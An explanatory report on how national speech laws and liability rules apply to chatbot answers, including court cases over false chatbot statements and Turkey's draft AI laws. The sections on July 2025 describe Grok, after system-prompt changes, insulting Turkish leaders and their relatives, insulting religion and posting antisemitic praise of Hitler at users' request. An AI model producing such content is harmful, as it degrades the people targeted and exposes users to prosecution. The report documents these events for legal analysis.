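# How national speech laws apply to chatbot answers

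## Which speech laws can a chatbot's answer break?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language, and some of the text they produce would be a crime in some countries if a person published it. A person can be imprisoned in Thailand for a limerick mocking the king, and in Germany for an essay denying the Holocaust. Speech-restrictive laws like these punish or block expression because of its content. Legislators wrote most of them before chatbots existed, with human speakers in mind. Courts, regulators and providers (the companies that develop chatbots or offer them to the public) now have to work out how these laws apply to text that no person wrote.

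### The families of speech law

A chatbot's answer can break laws that protect leaders, personal reputation, religion, the state, or the memory of historical crimes. A single answer can break several of these laws at once.

**Insult of leaders.** Thailand has one of the strictest laws against lèse-majesté, the offence of insulting a monarch. Section 112 of its Penal Code, as quoted in Asia Media Centre's *Thailand opposition hit after royal law challenge*, sets three to fifteen years in prison for anyone who "defames, insults or threatens" the king, queen, heir or regent. In February 2026, a former opposition activist received 30 years for ten social media posts, or three years for each, according to the civil-liberties tracker CIVICUS Monitor. Some republics have similar laws to protect their presidents. Article 299 of the Turkish Penal Code, reproduced by the Turkish website Daktilo1984,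 sets one to four years in prison for insulting the president, increased by one-sixth if the insult is public. In September 2026, a court convicted the comedian Deniz Göktaş of this offence for a stand-up routine, then ordered Göktaş's release after almost three months in custody, according to Reuters' *Court convicts Turkish comedian of insulting president but orders release, broadcaster says* (2026).

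**Criminal defamation.** In some countries, a damaging statement about a person is a crime as well as grounds for a civil lawsuit. Turkey's Article 125 covers words and gestures that courts view as harming someone's honour or dignity, with higher penalties when the target is a public official. Prosecutors in Ankara are using this law against the legal scholar İzzet Özgenç, who helped write the penal code. They want up to two years in prison for twelve posts about a former head of the appeals court, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Turkey seeks prison sentence for former Erdoğan legal adviser, penal code author* (2026). Of the five families of speech law, this is the easiest for a chatbot to break by accident, since any living person can be the target and the request need not be political.

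**Religious offence.** About 40% of countries have laws against blasphemy or religious insult, with penalties that range from fines to death. Turkey's law is among the milder ones. Article 216 of its penal code sets six months to a year in prison for publicly degrading the religious values of part of the population, if the act could disturb public peace. Bianet's *Court orders comedian Deniz Göktaş's release after sentences for 'insulting' Erdoğan* (2026) reports that Göktaş received one sentence for insulting religion and another for insulting the president.

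**Offences against the state, and "false news".** The older laws in this group punish sedition and insults to state institutions, and the newer ones punish false information. Turkey's false-information law, in force since October 2022, carries one to three years in prison for publicly spreading untrue information about security, public order or health in order to cause fear or panic. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* cites a Turkish legal association's count of at least 93 investigations under the law by March 2025, 65 of them against journalists. Many concerned reports on the 2023 earthquake or on corruption. The Mexican state of San Luis Potosí has made it a crime to spread AI-generated disinformation intentionally. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the annual internet survey of the US organisation Freedom House, reports that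 the authorities there detained two online journalists in May 2026, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. The journalists were detained even though the law has an exception for journalism.

**Denial of historical crimes.** The leading examples come from democracies. Section 130(3) of the *German Criminal Code*, in the translation on Gesetze im Internet, sets a penalty of up to five years in prison or a fine for publicly approving of, denying or playing down the genocide committed under Nazi rule, in a manner suited to disturbing the public peace. The legal journal *JUSTICE* notes that conspiracy stories about Jews often appear alongside such statements, and may be punishable as incitement to hatred under another paragraph of the same section. If a user coaxes a chatbot into writing such a story,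 the text could therefore fall under both paragraphs.

### What cyber laws add

Over the past decade or so, many governments have added internet laws to these offences. UNESCO's *The "misuse" of the judicial system to attack freedom of expression* (2022) found that several states were toughening or reviving defamation and insult offences through laws on cybersecurity, "fake news" and hate speech. According to OCCRP's *UNESCO: Journalists Increasingly Silenced by Abusive Lawsuits*, the agency counted at least 57 new laws and regulations in 44 countries whose vague wording or disproportionate punishments could threaten free expression.

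Some of these laws make the same words a second offence. In Thailand, offensive comments about the monarchy are also a serious crime under section 14 of the Computer-Related Crime Act, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Thailand* (2026). The overlap does not always lengthen the sentence. In April 2026, a Bangkok court treated a dance teacher's 2021 Facebook comment as a single offence under both laws. It sentenced the teacher to a year and a half in prison without suspension, according to Khaosod English's *Teacher sentenced to 1.5 years in prison for Section 112 Facebook post* (2026).

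Other rules apply to intermediaries, the companies that carry or host what people write. India's February 2026 rules require companies to label AI-generated content prominently. They also give social media platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove content that the authorities flag. Vesteinsson objects that three hours leaves little time to judge a complaint, so platforms will tend to delete. Withholding lawful content to avoid carrying unlawful content is called over-blocking. Platforms have a reason to do it, because missing a deadline can hurt them much more than over-blocking does.

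Governments can also block access to speech instead of punishing the speaker. An access-blocking order stops people in the country from reaching a page, an account or a whole service, and it works even when the author and the company are abroad. Turkey uses such orders on a large scale. A 2023 survey cited by Global Voices listed 219,059 blocked web addresses, along with 14,680 news articles and nine mobile apps.

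### Having a law and enforcing it

Defamation is still a crime in 160 countries, according to the most widely quoted count in this field. The count appears in UNESCO's *World Trends in Freedom of Expression and Media Development* (2025), but its footnote cites the agency's own 2021 report, so the figure is about five years old. It also groups very different countries together. An older study by the OSCE, the security organisation whose members include the United States, Canada and nearly all of Europe, found criminal defamation or insult laws in three-quarters of its member states. Prison was a possible sanction in the vast majority of cases, so a great many countries with a free press could, on paper, jail someone for an insult.

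The risk a speech law poses to a chatbot's user or provider depends on whether anyone enforces it, and enforcement can change quickly. Prosecutors seldom used Turkey's Article 299 until Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became president in 2014. Daktilo1984 reports that 6,272 of the 6,860 cases filed between 2010 and 2016 came in the last three years of that period. By 2025 the yearly figure, which now includes the separate offence of insulting the state, had reached 59,780, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *207 minors convicted in Turkey in 2025 for insulting Erdoğan, government*.

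Enforcement can also start with a private complaint. Thai Lawyers for Human Rights, which defends people in lèse-majesté cases, had counted 291 people in 321 such cases by early 2026. At least 169 of the cases began when a member of the public complained to the police. Any user who dislikes what a chatbot wrote about the king could file a complaint.

The Oversight Board, the independent panel that reviews Meta's content decisions, built this distinction into its test of ten AI models. The board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) counts a jurisdiction as restrictive only if it has laws against criticizing authority and there is evidence that it actively enforces them. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey met both conditions. Permissive jurisdictions either have no such laws or hardly ever use them, so the United Kingdom and Thailand are classified differently even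 though both are monarchies. The distinction is rough. Freedom House took three points off the internet freedom score of Germany, a democracy, in 2025, partly for zealous enforcement of hate speech and defamation laws, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study: Internet Freedom Declines In US, Germany* reports.

### The human rights test

The usual yardstick for judging speech laws is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty. It had 167 member states by 2011, according to UN News' *UN human rights body criticizes restrictions on free expression* (2011). The independent experts who monitor the treaty set out how they read the article in the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). On that reading, no state may punish anyone for holding an opinion. Expressing one is a different matter, and a state may restrict it if the restriction meets three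 conditions:

- **Legality.** A law must provide for the restriction, in terms precise enough for people to adjust their conduct, and it may not give officials unlimited discretion.
- **Legitimate aim.** The restriction must serve one of the purposes in the treaty: the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or morals.
- **Necessity.** The restriction must be necessary for that purpose and proportionate to it.

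The state must show the legal basis. The right also includes seeking and receiving information "regardless of frontiers", online as well as in print. This part matters most for chatbots because the person asking a question has a right to seek an answer, whether or not a machine has a right to speak.

Some kinds of speech law meet this test more easily than others. Lèse-majesté laws do badly because the UN Human Rights Committee holds that penalties should not be heavier merely because of who was insulted, and Section 112 imposes a heavier penalty for exactly that reason. "False news" laws tend not to be precise enough. Defamation laws can pass because protecting reputation is a legitimate aim, though a prison term is hard to justify as proportionate. The Committee regards blasphemy laws as incompatible with the treaty unless they target incitement to hatred.

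Denial laws are harder to judge. The same general comment rejects general bans on mistaken opinions about the past, but in 1996 the Committee had accepted France's conviction of the Holocaust denier Robert Faurisson because his statements could feed antisemitism. A denial law is therefore easier to defend the more it targets hatred of living people rather than mere error. The German law's public-peace condition makes it easier to defend on this ground.

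None of this is much use to a defendant in Bangkok. The Committee can criticize a law but cannot strike it down.

### What the UN asks of companies

The treaty binds states, while the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) set expectations for companies and carry no penalties. Under Principle 23 (quoted in Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23*), businesses should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights wherever they operate. When a law conflicts with human rights, businesses should "seek ways to honour the principles" of human rights.

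BIICL, a British institute for international law, lists five things a company can do in practice when faced with such a law: comply in some alternative way, challenge the law in court, delay, refuse in what it calls "responsible non-compliance", or leave the country. Social media companies have often complied narrowly, by hiding a post only in the country whose law forbids it.

The Oversight Board argues that the duty goes further for companies that supply AI models to other businesses. It relies on Principle 19, under which a company should address harms linked to it through a business relationship. If a supplier's model does not generate criticism of a government, every client's product may have the same limitation, and the Board wants the supplier to tell clients about it. The principle was written before such products existed, but the Board's reading follows the text closely.

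### How a chatbot produces its answers

The core of a chatbot is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that developers have tuned on an enormous amount of text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, based on the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. After the initial training, developers use examples and ratings to shape how the model answers and what it refuses, a step called post-training. The result is a foundation model, a general model that many products can use. The same one might run the developer's own chatbot, a bank's customer service tool and a novelist's writing app, each of which adds its own rules.

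The same question can get different answers partly because the software usually picks the next word with some randomness, so the Oversight Board put every prompt to each model five times. Wording, language and earlier turns in the conversation also change which answers are likely. The serving stack, which is the software around a model in use, can add hidden instructions, filters and location checks, and developers replace the models themselves every few months. This variation makes it hard to apply laws written for publishers to chatbots. A newspaper can remove an unlawful article by deleting it, but a chatbot provider has to change the model or the serving stack to prevent another unlawful answer.

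It also matters who can read the answer. In a private chat, that is normally only the user. Germany's denial offence and Turkey's "false news" offence both require publicity, and Article 299 increases the sentence by a sixth only for public insults. Section 112 doesn't mention an audience. If the user pastes the answer into a Facebook post, a person has published it, and the older law applies with little difficulty. Some bots publish their answers themselves. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people publicly on the social network X, and in July 2025 a Turkish court issued a blocking order over some 50 of its posts there. A court can block a public reply at its address, and readers can complain about it, whereas the authorities usually learn of a private answer only if the user shows it to someone.

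## Who is legally responsible for an unlawful answer?

Most speech offences assume a single speaker who chose the words, meant them and addressed them to other people. A chatbot's answer has no such speaker. The user picks the subject and the model generates the wording. The developer trained the model, but a different company, the deployer, may offer it to the public. In civil cases, German courts have held companies responsible for false statements that their AI tools displayed, while American courts have put more weight on what the company knew and what damage followed. Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a prosecutor normally has to prove that a particular person intended the offence.

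### The elements of a speech offence

The details vary by country, but a typical speech offence requires prohibited content, communication to someone else, an author, a mental state such as intent, and a link to the country.

The law is easiest to apply when the content itself is prohibited. A verse that calls the president a thief is an insult whether a person or a model wrote it. Turkey's main internet statute, Law No. 5651, covers online text however it was produced, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Türkiye*. False statements of fact are harder, because a reader who knows that chatbots invent things may not believe them. Courts in the US state of Georgia and in Hamburg have reached opposite conclusions on whether this helps the defense of the company that runs the chatbot.

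Whether a chatbot's answer has been communicated to anyone depends on who counts as the speaker. If the company is the speaker, the user is the audience, but if the user is the speaker, a private chat has no audience because the user has addressed only a machine. Defamation claimants treat the company as the speaker, which is how Mark Walters, an American gun-rights radio host, could sue OpenAI over an answer that ChatGPT gave to one journalist. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) reports that the answer falsely claimed Walters had been accused of embezzlement. Some offences require a larger audience. Under Article 125, Turkey's general insult law, an insult made in the victim's absence is punishable only if it reaches at least three people.

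A chatbot cannot be the legal author of its answers because it is not a legal person. Yurtsever (2025) explains in *Regulating AI Speech In Turkey* that, without special rules for AI, authorities reason by analogy. They can look at the user's prompting, the developer's design choices or the platform's power to publish and remove content. In a civil case, a company can be held liable. But Article 20 of the Turkish Penal Code rules out criminal penalties for companies, so a prosecutor would have to find an engineer or a manager to charge.

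Intent is the hardest element to prove. The writer of a threatening email chooses every word, but a chatbot user does not, and the same prompt can produce different answers. Yurtsever (2026), in *The Criminal Liability Trap In AI Regulation*, concludes that an unlawful answer does not by itself show what the user wanted. A court would need to look at what the prompt asked for, whether the user kept steering the model towards unlawful text, whether the same system produces that text again, and what the user did next. A user who asked only for a poem about the president can plausibly deny wanting the insult it contained. That denial is not plausible if the user asked for an insult, even though the model generated the wording.

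Usually nobody at a chatbot company reads an answer before the user does, so a prosecutor would have to show that someone was at fault in how they built or ran the system.

The link to the territory has been fairly easy to establish so far. In September 2025 a Hamburg court, LG Hamburg (2025), accepted jurisdiction over a post by xAI's chatbot Grok because the post was in German, appeared under a German user's post and concerned a German association. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI* notes that the court did not rely on Grok's mere availability in Germany. A reply in Turkish to a user in Ankara about Turkey's president would have at least as strong a link to Turkey. Turkish police can arrest the user, but enforcing the law against the developer is harder if its staff and money are in California, which is one reason Turkey relies so much on blocking.

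### The same verse in private and in public

If a user in Ankara asks a chatbot for a verse insulting the president, the obvious charge is under Article 299, which makes insulting the president a crime.

Intent is easy to show when a user has asked for an insult in a private chat, but nobody else has read the verse. Article 299 sets no minimum audience. If a court applies the three-person rule from Article 125, the user has committed no offence so far. Otherwise, the user faces some risk even in private, though the authorities would first have to learn of the chat.

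The deployer delivered the insulting verse only to the user who asked for it. The developer trained a model that can write insults, as almost any capable model can. Nobody at either company knew about the verse, so the criminal case against them is weak.

Posting the verse on Facebook would make the user a publisher, but the companies' legal position would hardly change. People who share AI material are also the easiest for authorities to pursue, as with the two journalists detained in San Luis Potosí.

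Now suppose the user makes the same request in a public post on a social network and tags a bot, which replies publicly. The user knew that the reply would be public, so a prosecutor could present the bot as the user's tool. Because the insult is public, the maximum sentence rises from four years to four years and eight months. The user's best defence is that someone else's account published the verse, in words the user had not seen beforehand.

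The deployer's position changes most, because it now displays an insult to the president on an account it runs and can delete the reply. A court can order the reply blocked, as a Turkish court did with Grok's posts in July 2025. If somebody complains and the deployer leaves the reply up, its staff can no longer say they did not know about it.

A public reply changes less for a developer that only supplies the model. The developer still did not publish anything, and its responsibility depends on whether its staff knew that the model kept producing such text. However, many companies both supply the model and publish its replies. xAI, for example, built Grok and runs the account on which Grok replies.

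### Why host protections may not apply

Social networks are not liable for most of what their users post. Under Article 6 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a company that stores a user's content is generally not liable for it unless the company learns that the content is illegal and fails to act quickly. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is broader and bars most civil claims against online services over content somebody else provided. Both rules exist because a host did not write the content and cannot check all of it. A chatbot provider has trouble making that argument about text its own model generated.

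A regional court in Munich considered the argument in May 2026. In LG München I (2026), two related publishing companies sued Google over AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear with its search results. When someone typed the name of the publishers' online shop, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and other dubious practices. Google replied that it was only a search engine displaying other people's information and should be liable only after someone alerted it to an obvious violation.

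The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements. Google's AI had put the results into its own words and structure, and had added advice on what to do. More importantly, it had made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It had apparently confused the publishers with other firms, and the first source it listed did not mention the publishers. The judges reasoned that Google was responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and only it could influence the AI's algorithms.

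They also explained why the usual reasons for protecting search engines did not apply to AI summaries. A search engine cannot be expected to investigate every site it links to, but Google could at least compare its summary with the pages it was based on. People can use the internet without AI summaries, since ordinary links make it searchable. And if Google had the protection of a host, the victims might have nobody to sue, because the owners of the linked sites had never made the false claims and Google would have to act only on obvious violations.

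Google also argued that users know they should check AI answers and could follow the links, but the court rejected this defence. It compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article corrects it, and said a summary would not be much use if everyone had to check it.

The court considered whether a company should have to check a summary only after a complaint. That rule would not have helped Google, because the publishers' lawyers had complained by email on 2 February. Google sent them to an online form and three weeks later asked for more information. The court banned most of the disputed statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

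The ruling concerned a false answer given to people searching for the publishers, so it does not settle who is responsible when a user requests the unlawful content, as the user in Ankara did by asking for an insulting verse. The company could argue that the user supplied the idea, but the wording would still come from its model, and the court's point about control over the algorithms would still apply. A provider has a better claim to be a host when its chatbot only repeats text that the user pasted in.

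### How courts have handled false statements by chatbots

Civil defamation cases are the best evidence of how courts assign responsibility for generated text, because several have now reached a ruling. In each, the claimant sued the company rather than the person who typed the prompt.

The Hamburg case began on 6 August 2025, when Grok answered a user on X with a list of German organisations that supposedly depended on state money. The list included Campact, a campaigning association, which denied receiving any. xAI had a chance to respond but offered no evidence for the claim. LG Hamburg held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. The judges thought readers on X would not discount the post for that reason, because Grok described its own statements as based on facts. The court also held that xAI had adopted the post by showing it on its account. The court issued this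 interim order without an oral hearing, and it is unclear whether the order became final.

Walters lost in Georgia four months earlier. The court gave three independent reasons (Tedone, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, 2026). A reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had not shown any damage that the law would compensate. Because Walters was a public figure, he had to meet a higher standard of fault called "actual malice", which means that OpenAI knew the statement was false or probably false. He had not shown even negligence (Loeb & Loeb, *Walters v. OpenAI LLC*, 2025).

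The ruling depends heavily on its facts. The evidence did not show that the journalist believed the answer, so the ruling does not establish that a warning about chatbot mistakes would protect a company from liability when the reader is more trusting.

A more recent American case, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, has gone better for the claimant. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over 22 answers from August to October 2025, including false statements that he had been accused of rape and had a criminal record. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the claim (Adams, 2026). Google had argued that Starbuck failed to show damage, publication to other people or actual malice, but it had not argued host immunity.

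Starbuck's strongest point is that Google had been warned. He had complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and February 2024, and Google's legal department had received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The first of the 22 answers came two days after the second letter. Repeated complaints about the same person make it harder for a company to say that it did not know. Such complaints could matter in criminal cases too, since they are one of the few ways to show what people at a company knew about a model's answers.

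Other parts of the case are weaker because Starbuck relies on Google's chatbot for the claims that 2,843,917 users received false statements and that Google deliberately biased the chatbot against political opponents of Google's executives. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge would not yet rule out that the AI could "review and understand its own programming". But a language model generates plausible text and normally has no access to records of its own use, so what it says about itself is poor evidence. At this stage, Delaware judges ask only whether the claimant could conceivably win. Google had accepted, for this motion only, that an AI's answer can be defamatory, so the judge did not decide that question.

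Two other American cases have produced no ruling on who the author is:

- **Starbuck v. Meta.** Starbuck sued over a Meta chatbot's false statement about the 2021 Capitol riot. The parties settled after four months, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*.
- **Wolf River Electric v. Google.** This Minnesota solar company wants more than $100 million because an AI Overview falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Customers then cancelled contracts. A federal court sent the case back to the state courts in January 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

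Wolf River may turn out to be the more important test. It can point to lost customers, which Walters could not.

The German and American results differ partly because the claimants sought different remedies. The German claimants wanted the company to stop, and German law allows such an order even when the company is not at fault. Walters wanted compensation, so he had to prove fault. A criminal court also requires proof of fault, to a higher standard. The German rulings are therefore good evidence that a court will attribute generated text to a company, but they give little reason to think it would convict anyone who works there.

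The Hamburg and Munich rulings leave some doubt about which company is responsible when two are involved. The Hamburg court relied on the display of the post on xAI's account, and the Munich court mainly on Google's control over its AI. The difference didn't matter in those cases because xAI and Google each ran a tool they had built. But if a newspaper runs a public chatbot on another company's model, the newspaper displays the answers and the developer controls the model, so a claimant could make a case against either.

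### Turkey's three draft laws

Bill No. 2/3358, submitted to Turkey's parliament on 7 November 2025, would settle some of these questions by amending the Penal Code, the internet law and several other laws. According to Gide's *Draft Law on Measures Concerning AI-Generated Content*, a user who directs an AI system to commit the offence of insult would be the principal offender, and a developer would face greater liability if the system's design or training made the offence easier.

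A Turkish bill would add a clause about AI users to the article on insult, but the clause isn't limited to insult. Yalçın (2025), in *Amendment Proposal Regarding AI Systems In Türkiye*, translates it as covering any user who gets an AI system to do something that the Penal Code makes a crime. It would therefore also cover users who get an AI system to insult the president.

The penalty rises by half for developers whose design or training "enables" the crime. If this applied to the public verse from Ankara, the user's maximum would be four years and eight months and the developer's would be seven years. A developer who had never heard of the verse could face a longer sentence than the user who asked for it. The clause also does not specify what a developer must have known or intended. Almost every general-purpose model can write an insult, so on a literal reading almost every developer has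 enabled one.

The bill would also speed up removal by making content providers and AI developers jointly responsible for blocking or removing generated output within six hours if it violates personal rights or endangers public security. Joint responsibility makes sense when one company is both provider and developer, but it works badly when the developer only supplies a model, because it may have no access to the website where the text appeared. Yalçın notes that the bill never defines "developer" and does not distinguish companies that build AI systems from companies that deploy them.

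The authorities could also order content removed or blocked for the crime of insult. According to CBC Law's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill Of Law Is On The Agenda* (2025), the Penal Code would also apply to social networks on which AI operates. The telecoms regulator could issue urgent blocking orders over AI content that threatened public order or election security. Ignoring these orders could bring fines of up to 10 million lira (about €204,500).

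Members of parliament have submitted two other drafts that are easy to confuse with this one. Babalioglu, Celik and Bahar describe the December 2025 draft in *Türkiye’s parliament receives first criminal regulation on AI-generated content*, and CMS describes the January 2026 draft in *Türkiye proposes amendment to data protection law*.

| Submitted | What it would do | Who would be liable | Penalty |
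|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2025 | Treat directing an AI to commit a crime as committing it; require removal of some output within six hours | Users, developers and content providers | The penalty for the crime itself, raised by half for developers |
| 5 December 2025 | Require a visible label on AI-generated content | Content providers | One to three years in prison, under the "false news" law |
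| 9 January 2026 | Penalise the sharing of AI-generated communications without the individual's consent | Social media and other digital platforms | 5% of the previous year's turnover for each communication |

Under the December draft, a user who posted a harmless generated verse without a label might commit an offence, and the sentence would rise by half if they concealed their identity. The January draft fines the platform instead of penalising the uploader.

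None of the three appears to have become law. Digital Policy Alert's *Bill establishing content moderation obligations within an AI legal framework* lists the November bill as under deliberation. On 18 November 2026, Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye considers labeling requirements for AI-generated content* reported that the government was still considering mandatory labels, this time as part of a judicial reform package, so parliament had probably not passed the December draft. The January draft's status is less certain because CMS's description dates from around the time it was submitted.

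The November bill's history is somewhat unclear. CBC Law dates its submission to 23 July 2025. An early September news report, republished in Düşünce Suçu?!na Karşı Girişim's *Artificial intelligence regulation submitted to Parliament* (2025), describes a bill with the same main provisions and names Halil Öztürk, a member of parliament for the nationalist party MHP, as its author. The November text may be a resubmission of that bill.

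### Should a prompt be a crime?

Critics of the November bill object that it comes close to punishing people for asking. People write prompts to test a system, translate something offensive, draft satire or explore a hypothetical. Yurtsever argues that if the prompt itself creates liability, the law can begin to "punish inquiry rather than expression". For example, a journalist testing whether a chatbot will insult the president has to ask it for an insult. People who write private prompts are often only seeking information, which the right to free expression also protects.

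Yurtsever is just as critical of the rule for developers, arguing that criminal punishment should follow from a person's own fault. A developer should therefore be liable only for knowingly enabling unlawful use, intentionally helping with it, or recklessly ignoring a documented problem. Otherwise, Yurtsever expects companies to protect themselves by tightening their filters and avoiding sensitive subjects in Turkey, so users there will lose lawful answers along with unlawful ones.

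Supporters of stricter liability reply that generated text can do harm and that someone must be held responsible for it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling for this reason and call it "the accountability we need". The case for stricter liability is strong when a company's tool publicly describes a business as a scam. The business cannot sue the software, the person who searched did nothing wrong, and only the company can fix the fault.

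Others think companies should bear less responsibility. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI, 2025) defends the outcome in Walters, under which a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's false claim is easier to sue than the chatbot's maker. It argues that the ruling gives companies a reason to warn users and try to reduce errors. This approach places responsibility on the person who chose to publish the claim, and a newspaper can check a claim before printing it. But it does little for someone like Starbuck, who alleges that the chatbot repeated the falsehoods directly to many users.

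The need for accountability is a good reason to hold someone responsible for text that reaches other people, but a much weaker reason to punish a private prompt, because a verse that only its requester has read has not damaged anyone's reputation. Turkey could meet most of the objection by limiting the clause to users who deliberately get a bot to publish an insult. As drafted, the clause does not mention publication, so whether a user could be punished for a private chat would depend on how courts read the underlying offence.

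## What have governments done when a chatbot's answers broke their speech laws?

Turkey has blocked individual posts by Grok, whose replies on X anyone can read. France has opened a criminal investigation that covers Grok, and Poland has complained about it to the European Commission. India has publicly accused Google of breaking Indian rules. Turkey acted fastest, within a day, and its courts have considered Grok's posts several times since.

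### What Grok wrote in July 2025

On Friday 4 July 2025, Elon Musk announced that xAI had "improved Grok significantly". Over the weekend, the company changed Grok's system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide every reply. According to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), xAI added an instruction to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if Grok could substantiate them. It reportedly also instructed Grok to treat mainstream media as potentially biased.

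Users in Turkey found that Grok would swear at politicians on request. Bianet reports that they asked for profanity about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, and that some replies also insulted the mothers and wives of the people named. Prosecutors said Grok had insulted the Prophet Muhammad too.

xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on Tuesday 8 July, but it later blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had brought back some old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. xAI found that these lines made Grok follow the lead of whoever was writing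 to it, including people posting hate speech. Musk's shorter version was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

The update ran for 16 hours, from about 9 a.m. on 8 July to 1 a.m. on 9 July in Turkey. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches probe into AI chatbot Grok over hateful content* dates the offensive posts to late on 8 July, so the timing fits xAI's explanation. It doesn't rule out the weekend's instruction as a cause, because that was also in place for at least part of the day.

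### The court order

Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation without waiting for a complaint. It covered the possible offences of insulting Atatürk's memory, insulting the president and publicly degrading religious values.

The prosecutor also asked for an access-blocking order. Ankara's 7th Criminal Judgeship of Peace granted it on 9 July and sent it to the telecoms regulator, BTK, to enforce. The most precise account is *Sanctions under Article 8/A of Law No. 5651*, published by İFÖD, a Turkish free-expression association that collects blocking decisions. It identifies the order as decision 2025/8170 and puts the number of blocked posts at 50.

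Article 8/A, the urgent procedure in Turkey's internet law, lets a judge remove or block online content to protect life and safety, national security, public order or public health, or to prevent crime. The president's office and ministries can ask BTK to act before a judge rules. In that case internet companies have four hours to comply, BTK has 24 hours to send its decision to a judge, and the judge has 48 hours to rule. Orders should normally cover only the offending page or post, but a judge may block a whole site if a narrower block is technically impossible or would not stop the violation.

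Insult is not on that list of grounds. The prosecutor was investigating insults, but the request for the block cited a threat to public order. İFÖD says this has been common since the Constitutional Court struck down Article 9, a separate provision that people had used to block content for violating their personal rights. Officials and businesspeople who once relied on Article 9 now present damage to their reputations as a danger to public order.

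This procedure let Turkey avoid the hardest questions about responsibility for generated text, because a judge can block a post without an identified author, a suspect or proof of intent. The order would have been equally valid if a user had written the text.

X deleted some of the 50 posts and hid the others from people in Turkey. Turkish Minute's *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account, citing national security* reports that the hidden posts stayed visible abroad. xAI said that it had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", and it temporarily limited Grok's ability to reply in text. These restrictions were a response not only to Turkey but also to complaints from other countries about antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler.

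### Was Grok banned?

News organisations disagreed about how much of Grok the Turkish court had blocked. Associated Press' *Turkish court orders ban on Elon Musk’s AI chatbot Grok* (2025) described a ban on access to Grok from Turkey, and Bianet called it a nationwide ban. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail, the court had blocked only some of Grok's content.

İFÖD's record of the decision, which covers 50 posts, confirms Reuters's account. The transport and infrastructure minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said at the time that Turkey had not imposed a total ban but would do so if necessary. Global Voices found Grok still accessible in Turkey after the order, and Bianet's report of a ban also noted that people could still use it.

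The confusion probably began when the prosecutor announced an "access ban" over Grok's remarks without specifying how much of Grok it covered. Turkish officials use that term both for blocking one post and for blocking an entire website.

Uraloğlu also gave the clearest official view of who was to blame. In Daily Sabah's *Türkiye launches probe into X's Grok, threatens full access ban*, the minister argues that AI is software that acts within the limits people set for it, so it is "unacceptable for it to insult people upon request". This view holds the company responsible even though users asked for the insults, but the Turkish bill of November 2025 would treat those users as the main offenders.

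### What Turkey did next

It is unclear whether the criminal investigation has ended or, if so, how. In August 2026, *DOSYA* (2026), a collection of articles on Grok by Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, still described the investigation as the point when the dispute became a legal one.

In September 2025, Turkey ordered Grok's entire X account blocked, again citing national security and public order. İFÖD found a similar order against Ask Perplexity, the X account of another AI service, but could not identify the decisions behind either order. X left both accounts visible in Turkey. Almost a year later, Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* reported that the order against Grok's account had still not been enforced.

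X's refusal is unusual. İFÖD counted at least 1,270 X accounts that Turkish authorities ordered blocked in September 2026 alone. X hid at least 90% of them, according to Turkey Litigation Support Project's *TÜRKİYE’DE İNTERNET SANSÜRÜNE SON VERİLMELİ, PLATFORMLAR BU SANSÜRE ORTAK OLMAMALI*, a joint statement by human rights groups. They included the accounts of journalists, Amnesty International's Turkish branch and İFÖD itself. X has not explained why it refused in Grok's case, but one obvious difference is that Grok is the company's own product.

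Courts have also blocked at least 12 other Grok posts, and these contained something quite different from the profanity of July 2025. Expression Interrupted, a press freedom monitor, traced them to four disputes over allegations about officials and politicians:

- **Favouritism in hiring.** Four posts concerned a claim that a deputy minister's relative got a civil service job without taking the required exam.
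- **Stock market manipulation.** Three posts concerned Batuhan Mumcu, a deputy culture minister.
- **An academic appointment.** Three posts concerned alleged irregularities at a university named after Erdoğan.
- **Fake diplomas.** Two posts, blocked in August 2026, concerned a university linked to the wife of a member of parliament from a party allied with the government.

According to Expression Interrupted, Turkey blocked the first group of Grok's posts in February 2025. If that is correct, the blocking began five months before the order that news reports called the first of its kind.

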